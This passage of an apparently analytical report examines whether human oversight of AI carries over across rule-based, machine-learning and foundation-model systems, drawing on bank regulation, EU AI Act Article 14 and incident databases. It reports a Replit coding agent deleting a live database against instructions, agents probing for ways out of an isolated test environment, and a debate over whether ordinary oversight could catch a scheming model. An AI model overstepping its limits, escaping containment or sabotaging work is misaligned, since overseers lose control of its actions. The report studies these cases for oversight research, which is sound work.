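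### Banking and the models left out

American banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose on their trades. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which explained how banks should manage the risk that these models are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

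| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Theory behind the model | Banks should document it, and published research should generally support it | Examining the theory may matter for some models, but measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical for others |
| Results | Banks should compare the model's output with what happened | Much the same |
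| Criticism of the model | It should come from people with the right incentives, skill and influence | It should come from people with expertise, independence and standing |
| Simple rule-based software | No explicit exclusion | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A credit model from 2011 might have contained ten variables, each included for an economic reason. A bank could cite research to explain why people with unstable incomes default more often. A model with thousands of learned interactions has no comparable theory, so the agencies allowed other kinds of evidence.

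The comparison with results needed much less change. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 260 of them default instead of the expected 200. If defaults are independent, the typical random variation is:

*√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14*

The bank's result is more than four times that far from the forecast, so bad luck probably doesn't explain it. In a real recession, many borrowers get into trouble at the same time, which makes large misses more common and the test less decisive. But the arithmetic is the same whether the 2% came from a formula or a neural network.

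A bank can compare a model's output with later events only if the model makes a forecast. A language model that answers customers' questions doesn't produce a number to compare, and an agent that moves money may cause a loss before anyone has enough results to analyse. This may be part of why the old methods were hard to extend to these systems, although the agencies' stated reason for excluding them is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

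The new guidance therefore covers classical machine learning and traditional statistics, but leaves out much rule-based software, as well as foundation models used as chatbots or agents. Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls on anything it doesn't cover. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

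State officials were less willing to wait. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published questions, document lists and risk categories for inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

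The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Since an executive order that autumn, the OCC has used "super intelligence" to mean what US law calls artificial intelligence, not AI that surpasses people.

The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, but it sorts systems by what could go wrong rather than by how they work. Examiners may consider the consequences of a failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over, and how closely people oversee the system. For example, a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). The case of Knight's router supports this approach.

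Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the principles for managing older models may still be useful, but that banks may have to adjust how often they test a system and who tests it. A vendor can update a language model after a bank has approved it, and the same prompt may produce different answers on different days. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches and can step in. The person watching needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene".

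Neither document requires banks to do any of this. Under the April guidance, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards either.

### Article 14 and its unwritten conditions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names no specific technology, so it still applies when technology changes. It requires developers to design every high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

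The Act lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability required by Article 14 | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Nobody has a full list of what a foundation model can do |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not be enough, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests |
| Interpret the output correctly | A score or a fluent explanation may not show how the system reached its result |
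| Ignore or reverse the output | The overseer may lack the time, or may know less than the system |
| Stop the system safely | Nobody may have worked out what a safe stop is, as with Cruise's taxi |

Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes human oversight works, without giving evidence or clear requirements. This leaves standards bodies to work out what would make oversight effective. They also cite a warning that having a person in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

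Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why reviewers miss errors. A second review helps if the first reviewer was careless or tired, because a colleague may catch the error, but not if neither of them understands the system well enough to recognise it.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second person may catch a careless mistake, but both are likely to accept a stranger who looks almost exactly like the person in the database.

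Speed can also make it impossible to meet the requirement by direct supervision. Manheim and Homewood think that watching in real time as a language model changes complex software isn't meaningful supervision, because even the software's developers often can't foresee the effects of a change. Developers could test the changes or, in some cases, prove them correct. That would be a sensible way to reduce the risk, but it is a different practice from having someone watch.

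When Article 14 takes effect depends on which timetable applies. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards weren't ready. Under the proposed dates, Article 14 would not yet apply in December 2026. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, however, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

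### The wording that survived

Regulators changed all three duties that assumed a readable mechanism when they applied them to trained models. EASA moved the tracing from code to data, the bank regulators made the examination of theory optional, and the FDA came to accept a description of how the model was developed as part of the basis for the model's advice. The original duties still make sense for hand-written rules, which have the readable mechanism that trained models lack.

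Duties about outcomes worked better, but only where someone can measure the outcome in time. A bank can count loan defaults after a year or two, but an aircraft maker can't wait for three billion flight hours to measure the outcome. A bank that uses an AI customer-service agent may not know which outcome to measure.

Duties to assign roles carried over almost everywhere, perhaps because they are so easy to satisfy. An organisation can name a responsible person for any system. Uber had a person behind the wheel in Tempe, and Michigan had investigators, but filling these roles did not ensure effective oversight. Article 14 has the same weakness. Its wording fits every kind of AI partly because it doesn't specify how to tell whether oversight is effective.

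Regulators could close that gap by requiring organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch, as well as to assign people to the role. Airport security staff already work with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how many the screeners notice. A hospital or bank could insert known errors into a system's recommendations, with safeguards to catch any that overseers miss, and report the share they stop. The test would work on a rule-based alert, a trained model or a language model, and the organisation could repeat it whenever it replaced one with another.

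## What incident records can and cannot prove

An organisation that never measures how many errors its overseers catch learns about their performance mostly from accidents. Several groups collect reports of accidents involving AI, but these reports alone can't show whether an oversight practice carries over from one kind of system to another. To test whether human review works equally well on every kind, for example, we would need to compare how often it fails on each, and we can't work that out from a list of failures.

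### How incidents get into the collections

The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and is asked to do so even when unsure that the event qualifies. Editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A later copy, used in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), held 1,365.

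The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Language models then sort them into incidents (events that caused harm), hazards (events that plausibly could) and unrelated events. The page gives a figure of about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another, which would mean 3,700 to 11,000 a year.

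A third collection, AIAAIC, is edited by hand and had 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

None of these three requires an entry to state which safeguards were in place and whether they worked. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with *The Agent Incident Registry*, which catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems. For 390 of them, the public sources didn't show what had happened to any safeguard. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the catalogue to estimate how well safeguards work.

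### Sorting incidents by cause

Researchers who want to compare causes have to label each incident, and two people may label the same one differently. A common measure of their agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for lucky matches:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two coders who agree on 85% of incidents, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1.

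In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers labelled the 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database by type of failure, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. When its coders labelled how the systems had failed, their agreement on a similar measure fell below the usual standard of 0.80, so the paper treats those findings as provisional.

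Coders agree more when they work from engineers' own records. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 for 150 failures whose causes engineers had already investigated, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for 156. The studies used different categories, so the comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense because a news story about a car crash may leave out whether the software failed to see an obstacle or saw it and failed to brake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that public databases also lack this kind of detail. Both sets of engineers' records cover only recent AI services, so they can't show how older systems failed.

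In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues labelled 499 incidents by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. Hallucination accounted for 56. Only 23 involved people who failed to check AI output in professional work, such as lawyers citing invented cases, and 13 involved a safety feature that failed. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the harm was mostly non-malicious.

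A table of incidents by type of system would mix deliberate misuse with failures of human review, which makes it hard to compare oversight across kinds of AI. When a fraudster uses a voice generator to impersonate an executive, the person in charge of the system wants the harm, so human review hasn't failed in the way it did in Michigan's benefit office.

Mumtaz and colleagues come closer to measuring oversight itself. They searched the reports of 480 incidents for keywords, and 57.5% of the incidents showed signs that someone had withdrawn or suspended the system. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. The EU AI Act's monitoring requirement was at least partly met in 87.5% of those 24, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

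That gap is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers used how an incident came to light as part of their evidence that monitoring existed, so incidents found by monitoring were bound to score well. Companies also have little reason to publicise problems they find and fix themselves. And a keyword search for "shutdown" can't distinguish a company that stopped a system within a minute from one that stopped it after a year of complaints.

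### Failures without successes

When a safeguard prevents an incident, the news seldom reports it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but that no such system is widely used for AI. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

Without the successes, growing use alone can make a practice seem to get worse. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of dangerous errors on both an old system and a new one, and one harm in ten gets into a database:

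| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous errors (1%) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors that reviewers stop (90%) | 90 | 9,000 |
| Errors that cause harm | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harms in the database (10%) | 1 | 100 |

The database would contain a hundred times as many failures of review for the new system, although the reviewers were equally good. If they improved and stopped 95% of the new system's errors, it would still contain fifty times as many. In general:

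*recorded failures = n × e × (1 − c) × r*

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *e* the share with dangerous errors, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of harms that someone records. Testing whether review carries over requires *c*, but the database gives only the product of all four terms.

For one kind of chatbot harm, recorded incidents rose while the rate of harm may have fallen. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers estimate that such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations seeking this kind of support rose from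 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong would then have fallen from 60% to 33%. These estimates extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

California's records on driverless cars allow a firmer check, because companies testing the cars there must report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into phases of risk, and the two sets of labels agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06). During the period with mileage data, the database's incident count stayed roughly flat. Incidents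 per mile seemed to fall, but that trend could have been due to chance.

### Different systems, different records

The share of harms that get recorded also varies between kinds of AI. The OECD monitor starts from news tagged with terms such as "machine learning", "generative AI" and "self-driving car". A story about a hospital's drug alert might never get such a tag. The failure of the Boston thyroid alert would have been hard to record anywhere, because nobody knew about it for years. Expert systems were also decades old when researchers began building incident databases.

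*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents and that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language reports. As a kind of AI becomes ordinary, the press may stop reporting its failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing under-reporting outweighs the extra reports prompted by public interest in AI. If so, even comparing two years of the same database could be misleading.

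People also use newer systems for different things. According to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label the database's entries, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share blamed on a lack of capability or robustness fell. More deepfake scams would reduce every other category's share, so that fall doesn't prove that systems became more reliable.

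### A cause that fits every accident

If oversight means detecting, limiting, correcting or stopping what a system does, then every harmful accident is a failure of oversight. Someone classifying incidents could correctly label the Uber crash, the Knight Capital loss and the attack on Hugging Face "inadequate human oversight", but the label wouldn't help explain any of them.

A useful scheme for classifying incidents has to include the possibility that oversight was adequate. A reviewer could check whether the person responsible had the relevant information, enough time, the authority to act and a safe action to take. If one of these was missing, the reviewer would record which one. If the person had all four and ignored a warning, the reviewer would record the cause as their judgement or attention.

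Coders often can't answer these questions from press reports. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016), which is listed in the AI Incident Database's entry on MiDAS, says that 93% of 22,427 automated fraud findings were wrong and that the state began requiring staff to review such findings in 2015. A coder with only this article would probably conclude that the problem was a lack of human review and that Michigan had fixed it. That conclusion is probably wrong, because the agency's later figures showed many wrong findings among the cases that investigators had also handled.

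### CrowdStrike and the limits of ordinary oversight

Records are much better at disproving a claim that something can't happen, because one good example is enough. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case used them this way. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It said the model would need basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that it lacked these abilities. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company.

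The six reviewers thought this was more an intuitive analogy than a finding backed by evidence. They cited Knight Capital and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth.

The CrowdStrike outage is the stronger example because it was the only one to pass the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that the reviewers had to set this threshold themselves because the safety case didn't define severe harm. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm significant to humanity as a whole, and a defender of the safety case could argue that the outage doesn't meet that standard.

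Sabotage also differs from an accident because a saboteur has to make the change look innocent, whereas an engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide and gives colleagues no suspicious behaviour to notice. But the CrowdStrike outage suggests that a small, ordinary-looking change can do serious damage, and making one may take far less stealth than the best humans are capable of. The examples therefore weaken DeepMind's premise but don't show that Gemini could exploit the gap.

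The lesson about access should apply to any kind of AI. A company that lets one update reach millions of computers at once is at risk whether the mistake comes from an engineer, a rule-based program or a language model, and sending each update to a few computers first would limit the damage in every case. AI could make the danger worse because, as the reviewers point out, AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. But two disasters can't show how often ordinary controls fail, since nobody has counted the bad updates those controls stopped.

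### One coding scheme for eleven cases

We can ask the same questions about incidents from all three paradigms. In the table below, a reason depends on the paradigm if switching to a system from another paradigm, with the same staff and permissions, could have removed it. In the one new case, which Kumar and colleagues recount, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

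| Case | Practice in place | Did it work? | Main reason | Does the reason depend on the paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based systems** | | | | |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crew could prevent a launch | No | Poor training and a misunderstood command | No |
| Boston thyroid alert, 2009–13 | Staff relied on users to report faults | No | Users didn't notice missing alerts | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Automatic pause in futures trading | Apparently | It didn't need a person to react | No |
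| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff could disconnect the router | Too late | No procedure for halting it | No |
| MiDAS, 2013–15 | Investigators reviewed some cases | Often not | They followed the same faulty rule | No |
| **Classical machine learning** | | | | |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Accuracy tests before use | No | The model had learned from doctors' suspicions | Yes |
| Uber, 2018 | Operator behind the wheel | No | She wasn't watching the road | No |
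| Cruise, 2023 | Car pulled over after a crash | No | It misjudged the crash, so moving was unsafe | No |
| **Foundation models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Tests and a trial with users | No | Training rewarded much the same ratings as the trial measured | Yes |
| Replit, 2025 | Written instructions to the agent | No | The instructions didn't bind it | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Isolated test environment | No | Poor enforcement, and agents that searched for ways out | Partly |

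The reasons for failure depend on the paradigm in none of the five rule-based cases, one of the three classical machine learning cases, and, at least in part, all three foundation model cases. Eleven cases are too few to show that oversight depends more on design with each new generation, and these were well-known ones picked because they illustrate particular problems. Including MYCIN's advice on cholera would have added a rule-based failure that did depend on the paradigm, since it came from a gap in hand-written rules.

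Some of the answers are also debatable. Another coder might blame the Replit loss on the agent's access to the live database, which would have been dangerous with any program, and change the "yes" to "partly". The table is more useful for sorting explanations than for counting them. For instance, it separates the Uber operator's inattention from the Epic model's misleading test results, and the two problems call for different remedies.

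### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a practice and record every time people used it, including the times it worked. Suppose a group of hospitals has three kinds of sepsis alert: hand-written thresholds, a trained model and a language model. Researchers could add a second reviewer at each hospital on a randomly chosen date. Every hospital would eventually get the reviewer, and the staggered dates would help separate the reviewer's effect from other changes over the same period.

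For each alert system, the researchers would count the decisions, the dangerous errors, the errors that staff stopped and the patients harmed. They would also have to look for errors among patients who never triggered an alert, since a missed case gives staff no alert to review. Two coders would independently label the cause of each failure from descriptions that left out the type of system, as far as possible. Otherwise, a coder who expected language models to be uncontrollable might label their failures to fit that expectation.

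For each kind of system, the study would need about 47,000 decisions with a reviewer and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that the reviewer cuts harm from 1 in 1,000 decisions to 1 in 2,000. Three kinds of system would require about 282,000 decisions, more than the number of patient encounters in the 2026 study of Epic's new sepsis model. Comparing whole hospitals, or testing whether the reviewer helps less with one system than another, would take even more.

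Even a clear fall in harm would not show whether the practice worked for the same reason each time. To find out, the researchers could take away what they suspect makes it work. For the threshold alert, they could hide the three measurements from some of the second reviewers, using simulated cases so that no patient is at risk. This should make those reviewers less useful if they help by redoing the sum, but it should matter much less if they help by examining the patient.
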